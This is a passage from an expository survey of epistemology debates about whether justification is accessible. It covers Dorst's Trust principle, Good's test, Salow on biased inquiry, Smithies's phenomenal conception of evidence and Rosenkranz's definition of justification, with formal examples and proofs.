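Dorst's example of the argument for a basic income shows where Reflection goes wrong. If the argument is good, your evidence makes it 0.8 probable that it is good. If it isn't, your evidence makes this only 0.4 probable. So learning that the probability was 0.8 would give you new evidence, because you could work out that the argument was good, and the probability would then rise to 1.

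Adam Elga therefore proposed New Reflection, the principle that if you learn what all the evidential probabilities are, you should update them on that information before adopting them. In the example, this update changes 0.8 to 1, which is the right answer.

But New Reflection allows evidence that points away from the truth. In another of Dorst's cases, Sybil and Phan share their evidence and know that exactly one of them has judged it correctly. Sybil is 0.9 confident that Phan did, and Phan is 0.9 confident that Sybil did. So if Sybil judged it correctly, the evidence makes it 0.9 probable that Phan did, and vice versa. New Reflection permits this because Sybil and Phan would agree completely once they learned who was right.

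Dorst proposes a principle called Trust instead. In its simplest form, it is:

Pr(p given that Pr(p) is at least t) is at least t.

The full principle requires the same after you add any further information. Trust also applies to upper bounds, so given that Pr(p) is at most t, the probability of p is at most t.

An example from a 2016 draft of *Evidence* shows why "at least" makes such a difference. Three engineers with the same evidence disagree about whether a plane is safe: Lois is 0.5 confident, Mil 0.7 and Hiedi 0.9. Mil has judged the evidence correctly but isn't sure that she has. If she learned that the evidence made safety exactly 0.7 probable, she would know that Hiedi had been too optimistic, and her confidence should fall to 0.6. If she learned only that the evidence made it *at least* 0.7 probable, she could rule out Lois's view but not Hiedi's, and she would have no reason to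 become less confident.

The example about basic income satisfies Trust although it violates Reflection:

| What you learn about the probability that the argument is good | Probability that it is good, given this | What the principle requires |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.8 | 1 | Reflection: 0.8 |
| It is exactly 0.4 | 0 | Reflection: 0.4 |
| It is at least 0.8 | 1 | Trust: at least 0.8 |
| It is at most 0.4 | 0 | Trust: at most 0.4 |
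| It is at least 0.4 | Unchanged (0.8 or 0.4), since you knew this already | Trust: at least 0.4 |

Other thresholds give the same result. Further information makes no difference either, because the only thing left to learn is whether the argument is good. Sybil and Phan's evidence violates Trust because the probability that Phan judged correctly is 0, given that the evidence makes it at least 0.9 likely that he did.

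Trust permits the kind of mild akrasia that worries Skipper. If the argument is good, the probability that it is good is 0.8, but the average of the probabilities your evidence might support is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.72.

Trust rules out larger mismatches. If it is 0.9 probable that your evidence makes rain at least 0.9 probable, then rain is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, probable. Trust also implies that the conjunction "It will rain, but my evidence makes rain less than 0.9 probable" is always less than 0.9 probable. Conditional on its second half, rain is less than 0.9 probable, and the conjunction can't be more probable than that.

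### Is free evidence always worth having?

To choose among these principles, Dorst uses a test based on an argument I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose you can base a decision on some evidence at no cost and with no risk of misreading it. You should then expect whichever option the evidence favors to do at least as well as any option you could pick now.

Suppose you can bet a dollar at even odds that the argument for a basic income is good, bet that it is bad, or not bet. Your evidence favors the correct bet whether the argument is good or bad, so you win if you follow your evidence. But someone who used Sybil and Phan's evidence to bet on which of them was right would be certain to lose.

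Dorst finds the same problem in a version of Williamson's clock with twelve positions and a margin of one. After a glance, the probability that the hand is at an odd number is only 1/3 if it is at an odd number, and 2/3 if it is at an even one. If you had to bet on whether the number was odd, you would do better not to look. This is a good reason to doubt the model, because it is hard to believe that a free glance at a clock could make you worse off when you use what you see correctly. Williamson could still accept the result as a surprising effect of poor eyesight.

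Dorst originally conjectured that evidence passes Good's test whenever it satisfies Trust. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample in *Deference Done Better*. Someone is considering a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13, and gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The gamble has an expected value of −0.26, so this person should turn it down. The evidence might support any of three sets of probabilities, all of which favor taking the gamble. The person's probabilities satisfy Trust for every proposition, yet the person should expect to do worse by following the evidence.

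"Deference Done Better" repairs Trust by extending it from propositions to quantities, such as the amount of rain tomorrow. Under the extended principle, Total Trust, your estimate of a quantity should be at least t, given that your evidence supports an estimate of at least t. The paper proves that Total Trust is equivalent to Good's test.

Some externalists will think that even Trust demands too much. Suppose you have two gauges, each independently as likely to be working as broken. You can tell when a gauge works, but not when it is broken. If neither works, your evidence rules nothing out, so the probability that both work is 1/4. If just one works, the probability is 1/2, and if both do, it is 1. Now suppose neither works. Your evidence makes it at least 1/2 probable that both work only in the three situations where at least one gauge works. These are equally likely, and both gauges work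 in only one of them. So the probability that both work, given that your evidence makes this at least 1/2 probable, is 1/3. Trust fails because it requires this probability to be at least 1/2.

Dorst discusses cases with this structure from Williamson and Nilanjan Das, and replies that Trust permits the structure if the probabilities are different. For instance, Trust would hold if your evidence, when neither gauge worked, gave probability 2/5 to both working and 1/5 to each of the other three situations. But nothing in the gauge example explains why the probabilities should be adjusted this way, so an externalist who finds the original description natural has a reason to reject Trust.

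Williamson has a further reason to reject Trust. It implies that whatever is certain on your evidence is also certain to be certain, which on his account of evidence is the KK principle.

### Fishing for compliments

Bernhard Salow proposes a different test: whether you could plan an inquiry so that you expect it to favor a conclusion you would like to believe. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, he argues that this is impossible, and that its impossibility supports an access principle.

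Suppose you want to believe you are popular, and the probability that you are is 0.5. You ask a friend who compliments 90 percent of popular people and 30 percent of unpopular ones. A compliment has a probability of 0.6 and would raise the probability that you are popular to 0.75. Silence has a probability of 0.4 and would lower it to 0.125. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125, which is 0.5 again. Choosing a friend who flatters everyone wouldn't help, because you have to take known biases into account, as Salow (2015) points out in *Access and anticipation*.

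If access can fail, you might be able to expect to become more confident that you are popular just by looking into it. Suppose the probability that you are popular is now 0.5, and an inquiry will make it certain that you are popular if you are. If you aren't, the inquiry will leave your evidence unchanged, with no sign that you have learned nothing. The probability will then be 1 if you are popular and 0.5 if you aren't, so on average it will rise to 0.75.

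Salow concludes that your evidence always settles what is and isn't part of it. The accessibility constraint requires certainty both about what your evidence is and about what it supports, and Salow's conclusion supports only the first requirement.

One reply is that the inquiry is one-sided but harmless. If you are popular, your probability that you are popular rises from 0.5 to 1, and if you aren't, it stays at 0.5. The inquiry passes Good's test because it never leads you to a worse decision. Dorst and colleagues give a similar example, in which the probability of some claim starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The probability rises to 0.55 on average, even though it moves closer to the truth in both cases. This is a strong reply if biased inquiry is supposed to be bad because it misleads people. Salow could still object that an inquiry that can never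 disappoint you isn't a fair test of whether you are popular.

An externalist can also question how you should update your beliefs. The average of 0.75 depends on the assumption that you add your new evidence to your prior probabilities, and someone who thinks evidence can go unnoticed may want a different rule. Dorst reports that Dmitri Gallow disputes how Salow formulates the ban on biased inquiry.

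Salow argues in *Elusive Externalism* that access sometimes fails, but that rational people can never suspect that it is failing in their own case, so they never have to be akratic. This resembles the peculiar uncertainty that Reflection leaves room for. On this view, rational people avoid akratic thoughts only by being certain of a principle that their own case refutes.

### How close do these principles come to JJ?

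Trust and Good's test don't guarantee the JJ principle. Suppose you are tasting a wine to decide whether it is from Burgundy, and there are 100 equally plausible cases. In 90, the wine has a trace of oak, and in 80 of those 90 it is from Burgundy. In the other 10, it has no oak and is always from Burgundy. If there is oak, your evidence makes it certain that there is, but if there isn't, your evidence rules out none of the 100 cases.

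Suppose there is no oak, and the threshold for justified belief is 0.9. The probability that the wine is from Burgundy is 90/100, so you have justification to believe that it is. But if there were oak, the probability would be 80/90, or about 0.89, and you would lack justification. Since it is 0.9 probable that there is oak, you also have justification to believe that you *lack* justification to believe that the wine is from Burgundy. So in this case, both positive self-intimation and negative infallibility fail.

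This evidence passes Good's test, because you use the information about oak when you have it and otherwise choose as you would have anyway. It also satisfies Trust. The conjunction "It's from Burgundy, but I don't have justification to believe that" is only 0.8 probable, so you don't have justification to believe it. But you have justification to believe each half, and Smithies's Moorean argument is about pairs of attitudes like these.

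JJ does not guarantee Trust either. With a threshold of 0.95, Sybil and Phan have justification to believe only that one of them judged correctly, and it is certain that this is all they have justification to believe. Both halves of the accessibility thesis hold, yet they would lose every bet on who was right if they followed their evidence.

A principle that Dorst calls Graded Access is much closer to JJ. Under this principle, if p is at least t probable, then it is at least t probable that p is at least t probable. On the threshold view, this is positive self-intimation for every threshold. It also implies positive infallibility. If p is less than t probable, then not-p is more than 1 − t probable, and by Graded Access it is more than 1 − t probable that not-p is more than 1 − t probable. So it is less than t probable that p is at least t probable. Graded Access is therefore equivalent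 to JJ holding at every threshold.

| Principle | Room for uncertainty about what your evidence supports | Akrasia it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility constraint | None | All of it, including small mismatches like 0.8 and 0.72 |
| Reflection | Almost none | The same, except where some uncertainty remains |
| New Reflection | A lot | Very little, since it permits Sybil and Phan's evidence |
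| Trust | A lot | Justification to believe the whole thought "p, but I lack justification to believe p," but not justification for each half |
| Graded Access | Some | Justification to believe p together with justification to disbelieve, or withhold on, the claim that you have it |

The example about basic income satisfies Graded Access, so you can accept JJ for every threshold and still be uncertain about exact evidential probabilities. But Dorst reports Williamson's result that Graded Access rules out almost all of this uncertainty in models with a single prior, where you can be unsure only about which evidence you have. Someone who wants JJ without the constraint will therefore probably have to allow uncertainty about evidential support itself, which Smithies rejects.

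## What could make justification accessible

If the JJ principle is true, something should explain why. Whether you have justification to expect rain depends on facts such as what the forecast said and how the sky looks to you. Smithies thinks justification can be accessible only if it depends entirely on facts about your conscious mind. Rosenkranz also thinks justification is always accessible, but allows it to depend on facts outside the mind.

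### From accessibility to consciousness

In the 2023 précis of his book, Smithies argues from the accessibility constraint to a view about what evidence is:

1. By the constraint, your evidence must make it certain what your evidence is.
2. Facts that could have been otherwise don't generally make themselves certain. The exceptions are some facts about your own mind, which you can know by introspection.
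3. These exceptions are the facts that depend only on your conscious experiences and your dispositions to have them.
4. So your evidence at any time consists entirely of facts of this kind.

According to the phenomenal conception of evidence, if you look up at dark clouds, your evidence is that you are having an experience of dark clouds, not that the clouds are there. On this view, a brain in a vat with exactly your experiences and dispositions would have the same evidence as you, and justification to believe the same things.

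Smithies includes dispositions so that his account covers beliefs. His example in *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification* is his belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The belief adds nothing to his experience while he is thinking about something else, but it disposes him to judge this consciously when the question comes up. He excludes the unconscious representations that scientists posit to explain how we parse sentences or see shapes, because we learn about those from science, not by introspection.

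### How much depends on JJ?

The accessibility constraint requires evidence to make itself certain, but JJ alone doesn't. In the earlier example with situations a1, a2, b1 and b2, JJ holds for every proposition even though your evidence leaves open what your evidence is.

The claim about introspection has some appeal of its own, since being in pain seems to justify you in believing that you are in pain. But Smithies says the strongest theoretical reason for his account of introspection is that we need it to explain accessibility. In the précis, he also defends it by appeal to akrasia. Suppose a mental state M makes p probable, but it is uncertain whether you are in M. Then you might have justification to believe p while doubting that you have that justification. Since nobody has justification to be akratic in this way, he concludes that it can't be uncertain whether you are in M.

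This argument doesn't establish certainty. Suppose being in M is enough to give you justification to believe p, and it is 0.95 probable that you are in M. Then it is at least 0.95 probable that you have justification to believe p. If the threshold for justification is 0.9, you also have justification to believe that you have that justification, so you aren't akratic. To establish certainty rather than high probability, Smithies would have to exclude much smaller mismatches, as the constraint does.

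Smithies also has grounds for the phenomenal conception that don't depend on accessibility. People with blindsight have no visual experience in part of their visual field because of damage to the visual cortex. When made to guess whether an X or an O is there, they are right in a high proportion of trials, yet they think they are only guessing and are surprised to learn how well they have done. Smithies judges that until they learn this, they have no justification for beliefs about what is in the blind area. They lack evidence, rather than the ability to use evidence they have. You can accept this judgment, or the judgment that the brain in the vat is as justified as you are, without taking a view on JJ.

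Smithies suspects that nothing more basic explains why conscious states in particular are open to introspection, except a general connection between consciousness and justification.

### Accepting half of the package

The phenomenal conception and accessibilism don't have to go together. Smithies (2023), in *Replies to Feldman, Greco, and Malmgren*, points out that he and his three critics occupy all four possible positions. He accepts both views and Anna-Sara Malmgren rejects both. Richard Feldman accepts the phenomenal conception but rejects Smithies's version of accessibilism. Greco (2023), in *Accessibilism without consciousness*, accepts accessibilism but rejects the phenomenal conception.

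Feldman's combination is coherent because your evidence could make you certain exactly which experiences you are having and still leave you unsure how strongly they support the belief that it is raining. The combination also fits his work with Conee, which defines internalism without mentioning access.

Smithies argues against this combination in the précis. He holds that ideal rationality requires you both to believe what your evidence supports and to avoid akrasia. If you are wrong about what your evidence supports, you can't do both, because following the evidence would make you akratic. So an ideally rational thinker must know everything about evidential support. But the argument assumes that the two requirements can't conflict, which Worsnip denies.

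Greco's combination requires evidence that makes itself certain but doesn't depend on consciousness. One could try to define such evidence by its function in the mind, and Smithies considers two ways of doing so in *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*. On the first, you have introspective access to any state that is ready to guide your thoughts and actions directly. Smithies objects with Ned Block's example of a "super-blindsighter," whose unconscious visual information guides her thoughts and actions in this way. On the second, the state must also produce a thought about itself. Smithies responds by imagining a "hyper-blindsighter," whose unconscious visual states reliably cause her to have true thoughts about them.

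Smithies judges that neither person has introspective justification for beliefs about her unconscious visual states. At best, the super-blindsighter could infer what her visual system represents by observing her own behavior. These judgments will not persuade someone who already thinks that Norman's clairvoyance justifies his belief about the President. A functional account faces a more serious difficulty because reliable mechanisms sometimes fail, whereas accessibility allows no failures. The account would have to define the state so that it always matches your access to it.

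### Is evidence what you know?

Byrne rejects the phenomenal conception because he agrees with Williamson that your evidence is what you know. His criticism starts from Smithies's distinction between two senses of "evidence." In the justification-making sense, your evidence is the facts that determine what you have justification to believe. In the justification-showing sense, it is the propositions those facts give you justification to believe, which you can use as premises in your reasoning. Smithies usually uses the word in the first sense.

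Byrne argues that the facts that make a belief justified needn't be part of the believer's evidence. Suppose Declan is justified in believing that there is a cat in front of him because his brain is in a state that normally occurs only when there is one. If this fact about his brain were part of his evidence, its probability on his evidence would be 1, and he would have justification to believe it. But Declan has no justification to believe anything like that about his brain.

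Smithies can accept this verdict about brain states, since he thinks that people do have justification to believe the facts about their own experiences. Small children and animals are a harder case. Byrne says that perception gives them evidence about their surroundings, which they can think about, but not about their experiences, which they can't. Smithies has to say that they have justification for beliefs about their experiences even though they can't form those beliefs.

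Byrne also has a direct argument:

1. If something is part of your evidence, you may share it with others by asserting it.
2. You may assert only what you know.
3. So only what you know is part of your evidence.

Smithies already accepts that everything you know is part of your evidence in the justification-showing sense, so if Byrne is right, evidence and knowledge are the same. Declan knows that he teaches at Ohio State University, but a brain in a vat with the same experiences doesn't teach anywhere, so it doesn't know that it does. Declan and the brain would then have different evidence, and the phenomenal conception would be false.

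Smithies replies that you can reason from a false premise if you have justification to believe it, so evidence in this sense needn't be known. Byrne answers with the example of a detective who has strong evidence that the undergardener is a murderer. If she tells the medical examiner that the undergardener did it, and the butler turns out to be guilty, she has to take back what she said. Byrne adds that we often ask what explains our evidence, and falsehoods have no explanation.

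The detective example depends on the rule that you may assert only what you know. On Neta's weaker rule, the detective may assert what she justifiably believes she knows, even though she later has to correct it. The point about explanation is more convincing, but it shows only that evidence must be true, and facts about your experiences meet that condition.

### Rosenkranz's definition of justification

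Rosenkranz approaches accessibility through the limits of what you can know. With K for "you are in a position to know that," his proposal is:

You have justification to believe p if and only if you are not in a position to know that you are not in a position to know p (Jp ↔ ¬K¬Kp).

Ashley's watch correctly reads two o'clock, but only because it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She isn't in a position to know that it is two o'clock, but she can't tell that she isn't, so she has justification to believe that it is. The owner of a lottery ticket, by contrast, can tell that she isn't in a position to know that her ticket will lose, so she has no justification to believe that it will, however likely that is.

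Rosenkranz gives an informal argument for each direction of the definition. If you could know that you are in no position to know p, this would defeat your reasons for p, and you wouldn't have justification all things considered. Conversely, if you survey all your information and still can't tell that you are in no position to know p, something in your situation must favor p strongly enough to stop you from telling.

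The definition needs an idealization, because without one a tree would have justification to believe everything. A tree isn't in a position to know anything, so for any p, it isn't in a position to know that it can't know p. Rosenkranz therefore considers only thinkers whose ignorance never results from missing concepts, inattention, drunkenness or the like. These thinkers can still lack information, be in misleading surroundings or need a margin for error.

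He combines the definition with four principles about K:

- *Factivity*: Kp → p. You are in a position to know only truths.
- *Logical truths*: if p is a theorem, so is Kp.
- *Consequence*: if p → q is a theorem, so is Kp → Kq.
- *Luminosity*: ¬K¬Kp → K¬K¬Kp.

By the definition, luminosity is Jp → KJp: if you have justification, you are in a position to know that you have it. Given the definition, luminosity is also equivalent to the ban J¬Kp → ¬Jp, the proposed alternative to the JK rule, which helps answer the worry that Rosenkranz is assuming what he wants to prove. The definition turns J¬Kp into ¬K¬K¬Kp and ¬Jp into K¬Kp, and contraposing the resulting conditional gives luminosity. Smithies couldn't derive positive self-intimation from the ban alone, but Rosenkranz can derive it from the ban and the definition together.

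### The proof

The proof uses the fact that Kp → Jp. If you are in a position to know p, then it is false that you are not in a position to know p. By factivity, you can't be in a position to know a falsehood. So you are not in a position to know that you are not in a position to know p, which means that you have justification to believe p.

Positive self-intimation (Jp → JJp) now follows in two steps. If you have justification to believe p, then by luminosity you are in a position to know that you have it (KJp). Being in a position to know something entails having justification to believe it, so you also have JJp.

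For the next two theses, suppose that you lack justification to believe p:

1. By the definition, K¬Kp.
2. Being in a position to know something entails having justification to believe it, so J¬Kp.
3. By luminosity, KJ¬Kp.
4. By the definition, J¬Kp is ¬K¬K¬Kp, which is the same as ¬KJp because ¬K¬Kp is Jp. So step 3 amounts to K¬KJp.
5. By the definition, K¬KJp means that you lack justification to believe that you have justification to believe p (¬JJp).
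6. By luminosity, ¬KJp entails ¬Jp. So by the consequence rule, step 4 gives K¬Jp.
7. Therefore J¬Jp.

Step 5 shows that if you lack the lower-level justification, you also lack the higher-level one, which is equivalent to positive infallibility (JJp → Jp). Step 7 establishes negative self-intimation (¬Jp → J¬Jp). Rosenkranz also proves that you never have justification to believe both a proposition and its negation, so negative infallibility (J¬Jp → ¬Jp) follows by Tal's derivation.

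The account also explains, without relying on luminosity, why you can't have justification to believe the Moorean conjunction "p, but I don't have justification to believe p." You can't be in a position to know this conjunction, because being in a position to know p would give you justification to believe p, which contradicts the second half. Since this is provable, you are in a position to know that you can't know the conjunction, and so you have no justification to believe it. Smithies's argument from Moore's paradox needs more, because it concerns justification for each half, and Rosenkranz denies that justification for two propositions always gives you justification for their conjunction.

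### Why KK can fail

Rosenkranz (2022), in *Replies to critics*, discusses a small model by Yiwen Zhan that can show how justification can be accessible when knowledge isn't. Suppose it looks to you as if there is a cup on the table. You may be seeing a cup, or looking at a hologram, with or without a real cup hidden behind it. If you are seeing a cup, you can rule out that the table is empty, but not that you are looking at a hologram with a cup behind it. If you are looking at a hologram, you can't rule out any of the three situations.

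| Your situation | In a position to know there is a cup? | In a position to know that you are in that position? | Justification to believe there is a cup? | In a position to know that you have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You see a cup | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hologram, cup behind it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hologram, no cup | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In every row, you can't rule out that you are seeing a cup, and if you are seeing one, you are in a position to know that there is a cup. So you are not in a position to know that you can't know there is a cup. This gives you justification in all three situations, so you can also know that you have it. But KK fails in the top row, because for all you know you are looking at a hologram. The model satisfies all of Rosenkranz's principles, so they don't entail KK.

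What your justification rests on can also differ from row to row. In the earlier article, Rosenkranz says that people in the Matrix have justification to believe that they have hands because of how things appear to them, whereas ours can come from seeing our hands. We can know that we have justification without being able to know that it comes from seeing. In another of his examples, traces of slime on the pavement can justify you in believing that there are slugs nearby, even if an alien fungus left the slime. You find the slime by looking at the pavement, not by introspection.

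### Objections to Rosenkranz

Martin Smith doubts that Rosenkranz can defend luminosity against arguments like Williamson's. The challenge that Rosenkranz answers concerns two moments a nanosecond apart, the last at which you lack justification and the first at which you have it. Suppose at the earlier moment you do your best to work out whether you have justification, and you don't conclude that you do. Your situation at the later moment is almost the same, so it seems you could do your best again and still not conclude that you have it. If so, you have justification at the later moment but aren't in a position to know it.

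Rosenkranz replies that this begs the question. If luminosity is true, anyone who has justification but doesn't conclude that they have it has done slightly less than their best. In support, he argues that the best way to find out whether you are in a position to know p is to try to settle p itself, and to conclude that you aren't if and only if you end up without a belief in p. If you do slightly less than your best, your conclusion about whether you are in a position to know p can fail to match whether you believe p.

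The reply is consistent, but near the boundary you might be unable to tell whether you have done your best or only almost your best. Smithies can attribute such perfect performance to an unlimited ideal thinker. Rosenkranz has more to explain, because he says his account is about "finitely improved versions of ourselves."

Julien Dutant objects to Rosenkranz's account with a tip-of-the-tongue case. Someone asks you a yes-or-no question, and you have a stubborn feeling that you know the answer, but you don't, and no answer comes to mind. If the feeling stops you from knowing that you don't know that the answer is yes, and from knowing that you don't know that it is no, then the account gives you justification to believe both answers.

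Rosenkranz replies that if you try for long enough and still can't find the answer, your failure becomes strong evidence that you don't know it. The feeling that you know it may persist, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you have measured them, but you should stop trusting it. This is a good reply for someone who has finished trying. But Rosenkranz's account also requires that you can already know you don't know the answer when the question has only just come up, which is less obvious.

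Daniel Waxman's objection to Rosenkranz's definition of justification concerns thinkers with limited resources. Suppose a mathematical claim has no proof short enough for you to construct. You don't have the resources to try every way of searching for one, so you can't find out that every search would fail. It seems, then, that you can't know that you are in no position to know the claim. On Rosenkranz's definition, you would therefore have justification to believe it, even though you have no evidence for it.

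Rosenkranz answers with a simpler case. You can open only one of two boxes, and you want to know whether at least one has something in it. Both are empty. After opening one, you can't tell whether you would have found something in the other. Rosenkranz says you were in a position to know that at least one box had something in it only if you would have found this out *whichever* box you opened. So when you find an empty box, you can conclude that you were never in that position. You therefore had no justification to believe that at least one box had something in it.

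Rosenkranz's answer is less natural if just one of the boxes is empty. Opening the full box would tell you that at least one box has something in it, but opening the empty one wouldn't, so he says that you aren't in a position to know this. He also says that you are in a position to know that you lack this position, because opening the empty box would reveal it. So to be in a position to know about the contents, you must be able to find out whichever box you open, but to be in a position to know about your ignorance, you only need to be able to find out by opening the empty one, and you can't tell in advance which one that is. Rosenkranz defends the difference by distinguishing the methods you would use, but expects to convince few people without a fuller account of methods.

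### Does JJ support internalism?

In 2012, Smithies argued that the view that justification depends on internal mental states best explains the four accessibility theses. Rosenkranz thinks this argument assumes either that if your justification is accessible, whatever it depends on must be accessible too, or that you must be able to discover your justification by introspection and reflection alone. JJ implies neither claim. In the cup example, you can know that you have justification without knowing whether you are seeing a cup.

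An internalist can reply that things look the same to you in all three situations, so the look is the natural explanation of why you have justification in each. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on a judgment about the best explanation, which JJ alone doesn't settle. Rosenkranz can say that the look explains your justification when there is a hologram and that seeing the cup explains it when there isn't.

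JJ counts against some forms of externalism. On simple reliabilism, for example, you may have no way of finding out whether you have justification, even by empirical investigation. Rosenkranz accepts that his account conflicts with externalist views that make justification depend on features whose presence or absence you can't discover.

The accessibility constraint supports internalism more strongly than JJ does, because it also covers how strong your evidence is. Rosenkranz doesn't claim that the strength of your evidence is always accessible, and Smith uses two trials to show a consequence of this. In one, two independent witnesses identify the defendant, and in the other, only one does. All three witnesses seem equally trustworthy, so you appear to have more justification to believe that the first defendant is guilty. But the pair saw a lookalike, while the single witness saw the crime.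 On Rosenkranz's account of degrees, you can then have more justification to believe that the second defendant is guilty. Smith finds this implausible, because you wouldn't change your earlier comparison if you later learned the facts.

The constraint rules out such hidden differences in evidential support. In models with a single prior, if your evidence leaves open that you are looking at a hologram, it can't include the fact that you are seeing a cup.
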